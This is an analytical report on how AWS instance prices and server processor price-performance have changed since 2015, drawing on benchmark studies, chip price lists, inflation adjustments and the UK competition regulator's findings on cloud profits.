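The m7i price is the least certain. It comes from a monthly price for the m7i.large in deepaksood619's personal notes, *Amazon EC2 Instance types*, where the region is unclear. It does fit the pattern in FinOps Weekly's *The Cloud’s New Normal*, where the price of general-purpose instances fell by 28% from the m3 to the m5, stayed flat with the m6i and has risen since.

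The newest Intel version of this machine therefore costs 10% more than the 2017 version. The older versions are still sold at their old prices. When AWS raised the price of reserving GPU capacity by about 20% in July 2026, it said all other EC2 prices would stay the same, according to TradingPedia's *AWS Raises GPU Capacity Block Prices 20% for AI Workloads* (2026).

Graviton prices started lower than Intel prices but have risen faster. The m6g cost 20% less than the m6i, while the m8g costs 15% less than the m8i. In the compute-optimised line, the newest Graviton instance, the c9g.2xlarge, costs $0.3478 an hour, according to Holori's *AWS c9g.2xlarge Price*. That is slightly more than the $0.34 for the older Intel-based c5 and c6i in the same size.

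### How price rises eat into faster chips

AWS launched the m9g on 10 June 2026 and promoted it in *Amazon EC2 M9g and M9gd general purpose instances are now available* (2026) as its best general-purpose instance for price-performance. AWS says it is up to 25% faster than the m8g. Because the price rose by 9%, Classmethod calculates that work per dollar rises by up to about 15% (1.25 / 1.09 = 1.147). The higher price offsets more than a third of the extra speed.

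The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the Intel line. AWS advertises 15% better price-performance for the m7i than for the m6i. If the price rose by 5%, that claim implies the m7i is about 21% faster, and the higher price offsets roughly a quarter of that gain.

Whether a customer gains anything depends on how many machines they rent. A company running 100 m8g.2xlarge instances at full load would pay $35.90 an hour. If the m9g really is 25% faster, 80 m9g.2xlarge instances can do the same work for $31.31, a saving of 13%. A company with a single m8g.2xlarge can only pay 9% more for an m9g.2xlarge, whose extra speed it may not need, or move to the next size down, which has half the capacity. FinOps Weekly argues that most customers are closer to the second case because they don't use most of the capacity they already pay for, and concludes that a newer generation just costs them more.

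AWS sells an instance for close to the old price. The m7i-flex.2xlarge costs $0.383 an hour, according to Vantage, which sells tools for tracking cloud costs. But flex instances reach full speed only most of the time, so Steinert and colleagues left them out of their comparison.

If price-performance improves 15% per generation, with about two years between generations, it doubles in ten years. Some early users measured larger speed gains than AWS promised. InfoQ reports that the database company ClickHouse saw a 36% improvement over the m8g without changing its code, and that Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, measured 36% more throughput per core in a six-month test. At a 9% higher price, that is 25% more work per dollar, which would shorten the doubling time to 6.3 years. But companies that test a product before its launch and publish the results aren't a random sample, so the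 true average is probably lower.

The compute-optimised Graviton line doesn't suggest that progress is speeding up either. AWS says the c8g is up to 30% faster than the c7g (*Amazon EC2 C8g Instances*) and the c9g is up to 25% faster than the c8g (*Amazon EC2 C9g Instances*).

### Why more cores didn't make computing cheaper

The largest compute-optimised instance had 18 cores in 2015, when AWS introduced the c4. The c7a of 2023 has up to 192. One might expect such a jump to bring down the cost of computing, but the number of cores in the biggest machine has no direct effect on it:

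work per dollar = work per core × cores per dollar

A customer who rents a machine with ten times the cores also pays for ten times the cores. The larger machine is more convenient because a job that once needed several machines now fits on one, but the job becomes cheaper only if each core does more work or costs less.

The price of a core on Intel instances has hardly changed, so any gain in work per dollar on them had to come from faster cores. The slides for the study's conference talk, *Cloud Hardware Evolution Through the Looking Glass* (2026), put the m4.10xlarge, the biggest instance of 2015, at about $2 an hour for 20 cores, or 10 cents per core. A core costs 9.6 cents an hour on the four-core m5.2xlarge and 10.6 cents on the m8i.2xlarge.

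The slides' summary of this is "dollars per core stagnate", but the other machine in them, the u7in-24tb, isn't good evidence for it. It was the biggest instance of 2024 and costs $125 an hour for 448 cores, or 28 cents per core. Much of that price presumably pays for its 24 TB of memory.

A Graviton core costs about half as much to rent as an Intel core, although it runs one thread instead of two. Each Graviton vCPU is a whole core, so an m9g.2xlarge has eight cores at 4.9 cents an hour each.

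Even within the Graviton line, putting more cores on a chip hasn't lowered the rent per core. Graviton5 has 192 cores, twice as many as Graviton4, but each core rents for 9% more. Steinert and colleagues found similarly slow progress for AMD server processors that companies buy outright, so cloud pricing may not be the main cause.

### Memory, networks and disks

A program needs more than a processor, and Steinert and colleagues found that the other parts of an instance improved at very different rates.

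| What a dollar rents | Change in quantity per dollar, 2015–2025 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity | almost none, apart from a new product line in 2016 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2 times |
| Network bandwidth | 10 times, on network-optimised instances only |
| Local SSD capacity | 2 times in 2019, little change since |
| Local SSD read speed | none since 2016 |

Memory capacity per dollar changed noticeably only once, when AWS introduced the memory-optimised X family in 2016. These instances offer about 3.3 times as much memory per dollar as the best compute-optimised instances. Among general-purpose instances, the m8i.2xlarge has the same 32 GiB as the m5.2xlarge but a 10% higher price, so a dollar rents 9% less memory than in 2017.

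The researchers conclude that memory costs on AWS closely follow those of hardware that companies buy, but their own capacity figures are hard to reconcile with this. The price of ordinary memory chips fell to about a third over ten years, while capacity per dollar on AWS improved very little. The two trends match only if the customer also switches from a compute-optimised instance to the x line, which compares different products rather than the same product over time.

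Memory has since become much more expensive to buy. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a shortage has tripled the cost of servers with a lot of memory. A customer who rents memory at a fixed on-demand price didn't benefit from the fall in chip prices but so far hasn't had to pay for the rise.

AWS doesn't publish memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read from memory, so the researchers measured it. Bandwidth for a single processor rose about fivefold, from 93 to 492 GiB per second. Bandwidth per dollar only doubled, because the newer machines are also bigger and cost more.

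Network bandwidth improved the most. The highest bandwidth on a compute-optimised instance rose from 10 to 600 gigabits per second, and bandwidth per dollar rose tenfold. All of this gain comes from instances with an n in their name, which AWS has sold in their present form since the c5n of 2018. Database Architects called the c5n a game changer because its network was four times as fast as the c5's for a slightly higher price. On ordinary instances such as the c4, c5, c6a and c7g, bandwidth per dollar barely changed.

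The tenfold figure also covers only connection speed, not what AWS charges for data transfer. Sending data out to the internet still costs $0.09 per gigabyte for the first 10 TB, according to FinOps Weekly, so moving a terabyte out of AWS over a c8gn's faster connection still costs about $90.

AWS introduced the i3, its first instance with fast local NVMe SSDs, in 2016. By 2025 it had 36 such families, but the i3 still offered the highest read speed per dollar, by a factor of almost two. Drives that companies buy for their own servers improved more than fivefold per dollar in the same period. Storage capacity per dollar on AWS did a little better, doubling with the i3en in 2019, but dozens of newer instances have added little to that.

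These differences matter because a program can run only as fast as its slowest part allows. Steinert and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that reads small pieces of data from its own disk and sends them over the network. The speed at which it can deliver data is

effective bandwidth = min(disk bandwidth, network bandwidth)

If the disk is the limit, neither a tenfold faster network nor a faster processor helps. From 287 instances with NVMe drives, the researchers picked out four good choices: the c7gd and c6gd for speed, and the is4gen and i8ge for capacity. All four use Graviton, even though this example needs almost no processing. Graviton's price advantage therefore extends beyond tests of computing speed.

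### What inflation changes

All these rates are in nominal dollars. U.S. consumer prices rose about 3% a year between 2015 and 2025, compared with less than 2% a year between 2009 and 2016.

With inflation at 3% a year, the unchanged price of the m5.2xlarge fell by 22% in real terms between November 2017 and March 2026. The m8i.2xlarge had a 10% higher posted price, but it was still 14% cheaper in real terms than the m5 had been at launch. Adjusting for inflation raises the gain in SPECint work per dollar from threefold to fourfold. Without Graviton, the gain rises from twofold to 2.7-fold, and the doubling time falls from 10 years to 7.0.

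The inflation adjustment therefore makes the later decade look better. It adds about 2.6 percentage points to the yearly fall in the price of SPECint work, but only about 1.5 points to that of the AWS index for 2009 to 2016. Most of the difference arises because AWS kept its posted prices still while wages, rents and food became more expensive, not because of any change in computers. That doesn't let a company with a fixed dollar budget rent any more computing, so the nominal figures are the right ones for planning a budget.

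### Did the pace change after 2016?

The headline rates suggest that growth in performance per dollar didn't slow. The doubling time of 6.3 years is almost the same as the 6.2 years implied by Byrne and colleagues' published average for 2014 to 2016, and shorter than the 7.5 years calculated from their index for 2009 to 2016. But the two studies measure such different things that this comparison is weak evidence.

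Steinert and colleagues' measure and the index differ most in how they value a faster processor. If an instance's price and memory stayed the same for ten years while its processor became three times as fast, Steinert and colleagues would count a 67% fall in the price of computing, or 10.4% a year. The index would fall by 21%, or 2.3% a year, because doubling the processor power adds only about 16% to an instance's value in the index, and tripling it adds about 27%.

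The same improvement can therefore appear as 10.4% or 2.3% a year, a wider gap than any plausible difference between the two periods. The 16% is uncertain because AWS's larger sizes have more memory as well as more processor power, which makes it hard for a regression to separate their effects. The 2.3% isn't an estimate of what the index would have shown after 2016, but the calculation does suggest that the index would have fallen more slowly in the later decade than the 8.9% a year it recorded up to 2016.

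The choice of instances also favours the later decade. The threefold gain compares the c4 with the best instance of 2025, as if every customer had switched to it. The index averages over old and new instances, so it would have fallen faster if it had tracked only the best offer at each date.

On the other hand, the comparison may understate the gain since 2015. Steinert and colleagues use prices from October 2025, so they apparently use the c4's current price rather than its 2015 price, and AWS still made some cuts before 2018. If the c4's price fell 5% after launch, the gain since 2015 would be 3.2 times rather than 3, and the doubling time would be 6.0 years. Several such cuts would shorten the doubling time further.

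| Measure | Period | Yearly fall in price per unit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS index, by listed features | 2009–2016 | 8.9% | 7.5 years |
| AWS in the UK, by processor power | 2010–2018 | 18% | 3.4 years |
| SPECint on the best instance | 2015–2025 | 10.4% | 6.3 years |
| In-memory databases | 2015–2025 | 6.7–8.8% | 7.6–10 years |
| SPECint without Graviton | 2015–2025 | 6.7% | 10 years |
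| m8g to m9g, at AWS's figure for speed | one generation | about 7% | about 10 years |

The table's first and third rows are consistent with a steady pace, while its second and third rows are consistent with a rate that fell by almost half. The second comparison is fairer because both rows divide processor speed by price, but AWS's old ratings of processor power are a crude substitute for a benchmark. A moderate slowdown after 2016 therefore seems more likely than not, though its size is very uncertain.

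The posted price of a general-purpose instance doesn't depend on any of these choices, and it has clearly gone from falling to rising. Through the m5 in 2017, new generations tended to be faster and cheaper. The m6i was faster at the same price, and every generation since has cost more than the one it replaced.

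## Have server processors themselves stopped getting cheaper?

Server processors still get cheaper for the work they do, but far more slowly than computers once did. In the 1980s and 1990s, computing power per dollar doubled in little more than a year. For server chips since the mid-2010s, most estimates of the doubling time range from about six to thirteen years. Price-performance on AWS improved at a similar pace, so much of the slowdown there probably comes from the hardware.

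### The record since 1940

The standard long-run series comes from the economist William Nordhaus, whose *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) compared 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to modern computers. The series measures performance relative to a person doing arithmetic by hand, who needs about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. Nordhaus rated the earliest machines by how fast they could add and recent ones by benchmarks such as SPEC, then joined the results into one series. Nordhaus found that computers had become between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times as powerful as manual calculation, depending on the standard used.

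Almost all of this happened after the Second World War. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), an earlier version of the paper, found perhaps a tenfold improvement in the century before the war. From 1940 to 2001 it found growth of 55% a year, which gives a tenfold gain every 5.3 years.

The pace was uneven, however. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports that, by Nordhaus's estimates, price-performance grew by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and by around 80% a year from 1980 on. A tenfold gain takes about nine years or more at the slower rate and less than four at the faster one. Computing had therefore been through a slow period before, though even then price-performance may have doubled in under three years.

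Later researchers found similar long-run rates. According to AI Impacts, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated a tenfold gain every 5.6 years for instructions per second per dollar and every 7.7 years for FLOP/s per dollar. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) found a tenfold gain about every five years since 1940, and every four years between 2000 and 2014. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Muehlhauser and Rieber drew largely on the same older dataset as Nordhaus. AI Impacts also noted that price-performance in Muehlhauser and Rieber's data appeared to drop sharply in the last few years.

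### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Two trends in chipmaking produced most of the gains of the later decades. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years as chipmakers made each transistor smaller. Dennard scaling meant that smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so a chip of a given size used about the same power however many transistors it held.

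The power a transistor uses for switching is roughly

power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Suppose a new manufacturing process shrinks each side of a transistor by a factor of 1.4, so that twice as many fit in the same area. Under Dennard scaling, capacitance and voltage also fall by a factor of 1.4, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses (1/1.4) × (1/1.4)² × 1.4, or about half as much power as before. The chip has twice the transistors and a 40% faster clock, but its total power stays the same.

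This stopped working when voltages could no longer fall in step with size, because transistors at very low voltages leak too much current even when switched off. If the voltage stays constant in the example, each transistor uses as much power as before, so the chip uses twice as much. Even if the clock stays at its old speed, the chip's power use and heat output rise by 40%.

Viktor Leis, who co-wrote the AWS hardware survey, explained in a 2023 post on the Database Architects blog that clock speeds have largely stood still since about 2005. Transistors kept shrinking, and chipmakers used the extra ones to put more cores on each chip. In the x86 design, which Intel and AMD both use, the largest chips doubled their core count roughly every three years.

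A faster core speeds up almost any program without changes to its code, while extra cores help only if there is enough separate work to keep them busy. Cloud providers can keep them busy more easily than most computer owners because they can rent the cores of one chip to many customers.

### Matching benchmark scores to chip prices

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, measured how the cost of processor work changed between 2000 and 2022. They took performance from SPEC's published results for integer tests (successive versions of SPECint) and floating-point tests, which cover numerical work such as weather models. Each type has a "speed" version, which measures how long one task takes, and a "rate" version, which measures how many tasks a machine completes in a given time.

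SPEC replaced its tests in 2006 and 2017, so the two economists linked the three sets of scores using machines that had results on both the old and the new version. One Cisco server, for instance, scored 83 on the 2006 integer speed test and 9.86 on the 2017 one, so they multiplied all 2017 scores on that test by 83/9.86, or about 8.4. This assumes that the ratio between two machines' scores is the same on both versions, but SPEC warns that no universal conversion formula exists.

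They then matched the scores to chip prices from three websites. One of these, PassMark, appears to collect its prices from Amazon and eBay. For machines with several chips, they multiplied the price of one chip by the number of chips. They adjusted all prices for inflation. Each test had between 204 and 299 observations.

Finally, they fitted a line with two bends to the logarithm of the cost:

log₁₀(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × year + β₂ × (years since 2005) + β₃ × (years since 2015) + ε

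Each term in brackets is zero before the year shown in it, so β₁ is the slope up to 2005, β₁ + β₂ is the slope from 2005 to 2015, and the sum of all three coefficients is the slope after 2015. For the integer rate test, the coefficients are −0.254, 0.145 and 0.058, which gives slopes of about −0.254, −0.109 and −0.051.

### Converting the logarithms

Coyle and Hampton multiply these slopes by 100 and present them as percentages, so the last becomes a decline of 5.1% a year. But the slopes are base-10 logarithms, as a note to their results explains, and an ordinary percentage is more than twice as large. The conversion is

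yearly change in cost = 10^slope − 1

A slope of −0.051 means that cost falls by 11% each year, to 10^−0.051 = 0.889 of its previous level. At that rate it halves in about six years, not the 13 years implied by reading the 5.1% as the annual decline.

| SPEC test | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 | Doubling time of price-performance after 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, rate | −44% | −22% | −11% | 5.9 years |
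| Integer, speed | −22% | −13% | −5% | 12.5 years |
| Floating-point, rate | −45% | −21% | −9% | 7.2 years |
| Floating-point, speed | −30% | −17% | +15% | none (cost rose) |
| Average as published | −36% | −19% | −3% | 21 years |

The published averages before conversion are 19.5, 9.0 and 1.4. The last suggests almost no progress after 2015, mostly because of the floating-point speed test. Without that test, the average cost fell by 8.6% a year, and price-performance doubled in 7.7 years.

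Before 2005, the cost of performance on the integer rate test fell 44% a year. This matches Nordhaus's pace after 1980, when work per dollar grew 80% a year, equivalent to a 44% annual fall in cost. The match is partly luck, because Nordhaus priced whole computers, but it suggests that the old pace lasted into the early 2000s.

### Why the four tests disagree

Coyle and Hampton also report performance without prices. The integer speed score, which measures single tasks, improved by about 33% a year before 2005 and by 17% a year in the following decade. Over the same periods, annual growth in the integer rate score, which measures many tasks run at once, rose from 32% to 42%. The two scores diverged mainly because chips gained more cores.

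Rising chip prices widen the gap between throughput per dollar and single-core speed per dollar. Suppose an 8-core chip costs $800 and its successor has 16 cores of the same speed for $1,600. The cost per unit of throughput hasn't changed, but a buyer who needs to run one single-core task now pays twice as much for the same speed, because the task can't use the eight extra cores.

This doesn't explain why floating-point speed did so much worse than integer speed. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other scientific computing raised the price of machines good at floating-point work, and that chip shortages during the pandemic raised it further. But the same demand should also have raised the cost of floating-point throughput, which instead fell by 9% a year.

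The way they linked the scores may be a better explanation. To convert a 2017 score to a 2006 score, they multiply by between 7 and 10 for three of the tests, but by only 1.3 for floating-point speed, because the Cisco server scored 116 on the 2017 version and 153 on the 2006 one. The 2017 floating-point speed test allows one task to run on many cores, which probably gave this server a high score. After conversion, newer machines with fewer cores would then look slower than they are, and their cost per unit of work would look higher.

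The integer rate test is the best match for the cloud, where the provider can sell every core and most customers run databases, websites and business software. It is also closest to Steinert and colleagues' method of running SPECint on all threads of each AWS instance. After inflation, work per dollar on AWS doubled in about 5.0 years with Graviton and 7.0 years without it. The 5.9 years for purchased processors falls between the two.

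In the same paper, Coyle and Hampton extended the British index of AWS prices to the end of 2022. They found that prices kept falling after the mid-2010s, but more slowly.

### A stall followed by a recovery

The date of the slowdown depends on where researchers place the breakpoints in the trend. In their abstract, Coyle and Hampton date it to the mid-2010s "but not earlier", yet the average yearly fall in their main results had already shrunk from 36% to 19% after 2005. They chose 2005 because Dennard scaling ended around then, and 2015 to space the breakpoints about equally.

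As a check, they repeated the analysis with bends at 2006, 2013 and 2017. In this version, the average cost falls by 29% a year until 2006 and by 25% a year from 2006 to 2013, which fits the abstract better. It rises by 5% a year from 2013 to 2017, though that isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, and falls by 14% a year after 2017.

The recovery is even stronger for integer throughput, whose cost fell by less than 2% a year in the third period and by 21% a year in the last. At that rate, price-performance doubles every 2.9 years. The 21% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 27%, but the whole interval lies above the 11% from the main analysis.

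Competition may explain this pattern. AMD introduced its Epyc server chips in June 2017, after years in which Intel had few serious rivals. Buyers who moved from Intel to a cheaper AMD chip got a large gain at once, much as AWS customers did when they moved to Graviton. By 2026, AMD had 46% of server processor revenue, according to Mercury Research figures in TechRadar's *AMD's 256-core monster EPYC CPU is its most expensive processor ever launched*. If the switch to AMD did drive the recovery, the 21% a year overstates how fast any one maker's chips improved.

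### The price of a core

Leis's blog post covers only AMD chips for single-processor servers, from 2017 to 2022, so a change of manufacturer can't affect its figures. Tom's Hardware's *AMD drops an EPYC $15,000, 256-core beast*, published in September 2026, extends the comparison with prices for the next generation, code-named Venice. The table shows the list price per core.

| Cores on the chip | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | Venice, due in 2027 |
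|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $47 | $52 | $57 | – | – |
| 24 | $45 | $52 | $56 | – | – |
| 32 | $66 | $72 | $85 | $85 | $87 |
| 64 | – | $69 | $78 | $111 | $103 |
| 96 | – | – | – | $111 | $83 |
| 128 | – | – | – | – | $78 |

The price per core rose until 2022 for processors of almost every size. Leis found that the number of logic transistors per dollar also stagnated, even though AMD's manufacturer adopted two new processes with much smaller transistors in that time.

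The newer cores are faster, however, so Leis also took account of clock speed and of how much work a core does per clock cycle:

work per dollar = cores × clock speed × work per cycle / price

For the 32-core chip of 2017, this is 32 × 2.0 × 1.00 / 2,100 = 0.030. For its successor in 2022, it is 32 × 3.3 × 1.57 / 2,730 = 0.061, twice as much after five and a half years. Leis calls the overall improvement underwhelming, and it is compared with the old doubling every two years, which would have produced a more than sixfold gain. But the gain varies greatly with chip size. Between the largest chips of each generation, it was only 12%.

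Work per cycle rose 15% to 19% with each generation in Leis's data. If it rose another 15% in each of the two generations since, the Venice price list implies the following gains.

| Single-processor AMD chip | 2017 | 2022 | Venice, estimated | Doubling time, 2017–2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 cores | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 6.5 years |
| Largest available | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 8 years |
| Best value in its generation | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 13 years |

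Performance per dollar improved least for the best-value chip because AMD's cheapest 16-core model of 2017 was already a bargain. The estimates use base clock speeds, at which chips don't usually run, and AMD says its prices may change.

Steinert and colleagues made a similar calculation for AMD server processors from 2017 to 2025 and found a gain of 1.7 times, where doubling every two years would have given 16 times. Their result implies a doubling time of 10.5 years, compared with about ten years for AWS instances without Graviton, both before inflation. The researchers conclude that the stagnation comes from the technology as a whole and isn't specific to the cloud. The similar doubling times support this, but the researchers checked only one chipmaker, and the second table shows how much the choice of chip can change the result.

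A different method gives a more favourable answer. Locati (2024), in *On being the cheapest cloud*, added $3,000 for the rest of the server to the price of each Intel Xeon processor, then divided the total by the number of cores. The cost per core fell from $590 in 2013 to $300 in 2018 and $155 in 2023, so it halved about every five years. Locati didn't count improvements in the cores themselves.

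Most of the difference from Leis's result comes from spreading the $3,000 over more cores. Adding $3,000 to the cost of the largest chips in Leis's data turns a 69% rise in the cost per core between 2017 and 2022 into an 11% fall. A provider with bigger chips does need fewer cases, motherboards and power supplies. But a server with three times as many cores also needs more memory and a bigger power supply, so a fixed $3,000 exaggerates the saving.

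### Discounts and electricity

Almost all of these figures for AMD and Intel chips use list prices, which large buyers don't pay. TechRadar describes AMD's list as guidance before negotiation and suggests list prices may have drifted far from what customers pay. If so, the true trend would be better than the published one.

As in the cloud, only growing discounts would distort the trend, and they would need to have grown enormously to hide the old pace. To turn Steinert and colleagues' 1.7 times into 16 times, the price buyers pay would have to fall by a further factor of 9.4 relative to the list price. A cloud provider that paid 70% of the list price in 2017 would now be paying about 7%. A doubling every four years is less far-fetched, but the same provider would still have to go from paying 70% to paying 30%. Growing discounts could therefore mean that the slowdown is milder than it looks,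 but they can't plausibly account for all of it.

A reader commenting on Leis's post raised another objection, that newer chips use less electricity for the same work. How much this matters depends on the chip. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a chip that runs at 200 watts around the clock for five years costs $876, excluding cooling.

Electricity adds a lot to the cost of a cheap processor. TechSpot's *AMD announces Epyc 9004* lists AMD's 16-core Epyc 9124 of 2022 at 200 watts and $1,083. The 16-core Venice chip uses 160 watts and costs $1,200. Its price is 11% higher, but its price and electricity together come to 3% less.

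For the most expensive chips, including electricity hardly changes the drop in cost per core. AMD's largest processor of 2024 has 192 cores, uses 500 watts and costs $14,813. The largest Venice chip has 256 cores, uses 600 watts and costs $14,904. Its price per core is 25% lower, or 23% lower with five years of electricity included.

Chipmakers' own efficiency figures need checking. AMD's *See how your next data center can pay for itself* reports 6.2 points of SPEC integer throughput per watt for the company's 192-core chip, but AMD divided the score of a two-processor machine by the power of one processor. Dividing by the power of both gives 3.1 points per watt.

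### Prices in 2026

The largest chips have recently become much cheaper per core. AMD's top model cost $123 per core in 2021 and 2022 and $77 in 2024, and its Venice model will cost $58. Intel's top Xeon cost about $139 per core in 2024, down from $181 in the previous generation, according to the hardware site TechPowerUp.

Cloud providers are among the main customers for such chips, so this could speed up progress in the cloud. It also partly reverses earlier price increases. Among the single-processor models, the largest chip's price per core rose from $66 in 2017 to $111 in 2022, then fell to $78 with Venice. Buyers of small chips gain less or nothing. AMD's 8-core model cost $527 in 2024, according to Wccftech, another hardware site, and its Venice successor costs $700.

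Existing server processors have become more expensive. *CPU prices jump 20% since March* (Kundu, 2026) reports that their prices rose by 10% to 20% within a few months in spring 2026. Intel had already raised prices twice that year, and AMD reportedly planned two increases totalling 16% to 17%. In July, Intel confirmed further increases, which added over $1,000 to the price of some Xeons (Shilov, 2026, *Intel confirms price hikes on select consumer and server CPUs*).

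The cause is a shortage. AI agents have increased demand for ordinary processors, which they use to run programs and simulations. AMD, Intel and Nvidia also compete for the same advanced production lines at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Waiting times for server chips grew from one or two weeks to as much as six months for Intel and 8 to 12 weeks for AMD. Kundu reports that supply may stay tight through 2027.

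At the pace Steinert and colleagues measured for AMD, a 15% price rise cancels about two years of improvement. The largest cloud providers may face the increase later than other buyers. *Вслед за памятью резко подорожают серверные процессоры* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site CNews, reports that the analyst firm Omdia expected increases of only 11% to 15%, partly because these providers agree prices in advance under long contracts. Contracts don't always protect smaller buyers. According to Ferreira, by November 2026 server makers were raising prices by up to 45% months after customers had signed.

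## Why can rental prices stay flat or rise while hardware improves?

Cloud providers pay for electricity, buildings, staff and idle machines as well as chips, so cheaper hardware lowers only part of their costs. They also decide how much of the saving to pass on to customers. AWS earns far more than its cost of capital, which suggests that its prices are higher than strong competition would allow. But this excess profit was about the same share of its revenue in 2024 as in 2020, so high profits explain part of the level of cloud prices but little of the slowdown. The price increases of 2026 come mostly from a shortage of memory, processors and GPUs.

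### What goes into an hourly price

The price of renting out a server for an hour can be written as

price = (hardware cost / hours of life + running costs) / (utilisation × (1 − margin))

- Running costs are what the provider spends per hour on electricity, buildings, networks and staff.
- Utilisation is the share of hours in which a customer pays for the server. Rented hours have to cover the cost of idle ones.
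- Margin is operating profit as a share of revenue.

Suppose a server costs $21,900 and lasts five years, or 43,800 hours, so the hardware costs $0.50 an hour. Electricity adds $0.10, and buildings, networks and staff add $0.20, for a total of $0.80. If customers rent the server 80% of the time, each rented hour must bring in $1.00 to cover costs. With a 25% margin, the price is $1.33. These figures are invented to show how much each part matters.

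| Change to the example | Price per hour | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.33 | – |
| Hardware costs half as much | $0.92 | −31% |
| Server lasts six years | $1.19 | −10% |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $1.50 | +13% |
| Utilisation rises to 90% | $1.19 | −11% |
| Utilisation falls to 60% | $1.78 | +33% |
| Margin rises to 37% | $1.59 | +19% |
| Memory costs six times as much | $2.17 | +63% |

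The last row is based on the assumption that memory made up a fifth of the server's original cost, so a sixfold increase in the cost of memory doubles the cost of the whole server.

Lower utilisation and a higher margin can offset cheaper hardware. If the hardware costs half as much but utilisation falls to 60% and the margin rises to 37%, the price is $1.46, 9% more than at the start.

A flat hourly price is also normal when chips get faster rather than cheaper, which is roughly what happened to AWS's Intel instances after 2017. If a server costs the same but works twice as fast, the hourly price doesn't change, but the price of a given amount of work falls by 50% because the same building, staff and electricity support twice as much work. Halving the server's cost instead would lower the price of that work by only 31%, because the other costs stay the same.

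### The same machine at eight prices

Steinert and colleagues compared what seven providers charged in 2025 for a machine with an AMD processor, 32 vCPUs and 128 GiB of memory. The last column is AWS's price in the same country divided by the provider's price.

| Provider | Country | Price per hour | AWS price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | US | $1.3824 | – |
| Microsoft | US | $1.3760 | 1.0 |
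| Google | US | $1.3519 | 1.0 |
| Oracle | US | $0.5920 | 2.3 |
| AWS | Germany | $1.6560 | – |
| STACKIT | Germany | $1.5203 | 1.1 |
| OVHcloud | Germany | $0.8554 | 1.9 |
| Hetzner | Germany | $0.3548 | 4.7 |

The three largest providers charge within 3% of one another. Steinert and colleagues doubt that their prices are this close because competition has driven them down to cost, since Hetzner, Oracle and OVHcloud charge much less. Even AWS's cheaper American price is 3.9 times Hetzner's.

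The three machines also differ in core count. Google's T2D has 32 cores, not the 16 that the study lists for every machine, because each of its vCPUs is a whole core. Google was probably much cheaper than the other two for programs that keep every vCPU busy.

A rough calculation suggests that hardware makes up a small part of AWS's on-demand price. Locati put the cost of an Intel server in 2023 at $155 per core. Doubling that to allow for more memory gives about $5,000 for 16 cores, or $0.11 an hour over five years. That is 8% of AWS's American price and 32% of Hetzner's. Many AWS customers pay less than the on-demand price, and some servers stand idle, so hardware must be a larger share of AWS's revenue. Still, relative to price, a change in chip prices should affect Hetzner's costs much more than AWS's.

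Data transfer charges widen the price gap between AWS and Hetzner. For each byte that leaves its cloud, AWS charges 50 times Hetzner's rate, and Hetzner charges only after the first 20 TB a month for each instance. The machine in the table costs about $1,009 a month on AWS in the United States and $259 at Hetzner. Sending out 10 TB of data in a month adds $900 to the AWS bill and nothing to Hetzner's, which brings the AWS total to about $1,909, or 7.4 times Hetzner's.

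Only part of this difference is profit. The large providers have more data centres, faster networks and many more specialised instance types, and they bill by the minute or second, while smaller ones often bill by the hour. A specialised instance can save a customer more than a lower hourly price would. These advantages are worth little to a company that needs only a few ordinary virtual machines in one country.

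The comparison covers only one date, so it doesn't show whether the gap has grown. But it does put a rough limit on how much improvement growing markups could have hidden. Suppose AWS and Hetzner had charged the same in 2015, and the whole 3.9-fold gap came from AWS holding back savings since then. If AWS had passed those savings on, work per dollar on its Intel and AMD instances would have risen about eightfold in ten years instead of twofold. That is still only a quarter of the 32-fold gain under the old trend. Gains in performance per dollar slowed for purchased processors too, so the true effect of markups is probably much smaller.

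### What the British regulator found

The best public evidence on cloud profits comes from Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Its *Summary of final decision* (2025) concludes that competition in cloud services isn't working well and that AWS and Microsoft each have significant market power. In 2024 each had 30% to 40% of the market for rented infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5% to 10%. Fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year, partly because moving data out is expensive and software built for one cloud may not work on another. The CMA also found that larger providers have lower average costs than smaller ones. If so, higher costs can't explain why AWS charges more than Hetzner for an ordinary machine, except where AWS includes something extra.

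To judge whether profits were unusually high, the CMA's *Appendix E* compares each year's operating profit with the capital invested in the business. A company in a competitive market should earn about its cost of capital, the return investors require for the risk they take. The CMA estimated the cost of capital at 10% to 14% for AWS and Microsoft's cloud business. AWS has earned more than that since 2015, and more than 20% since 2016 on the closest published measure.

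From these figures one can estimate how much of AWS's revenue exceeds a normal profit:

excess share = margin × (1 − cost of capital / return on capital)

In 2024, for example, AWS had a margin of 37% and a return of 30%. If its cost of capital was 10%, the excess was 0.37 × (1 − 10/30), or 25% of revenue. If its cost of capital was 14%, the excess was 20% of revenue.

| AWS | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
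|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating margin | 30% | 30% | 29% | 27% | 37% |
| Return on capital | 37% | 37% | 32% | 28% | 30% |
| Excess share of revenue | 19–22% | 19–22% | 16–20% | 14–17% | 20–25% |

In 2024, AWS could therefore have charged a fifth to a quarter less and still earned a normal return, if its costs and sales had stayed the same. For customers on Intel and AMD instances, whose work per dollar takes ten years to double, that price cut would have equaled three to four years of improvement.

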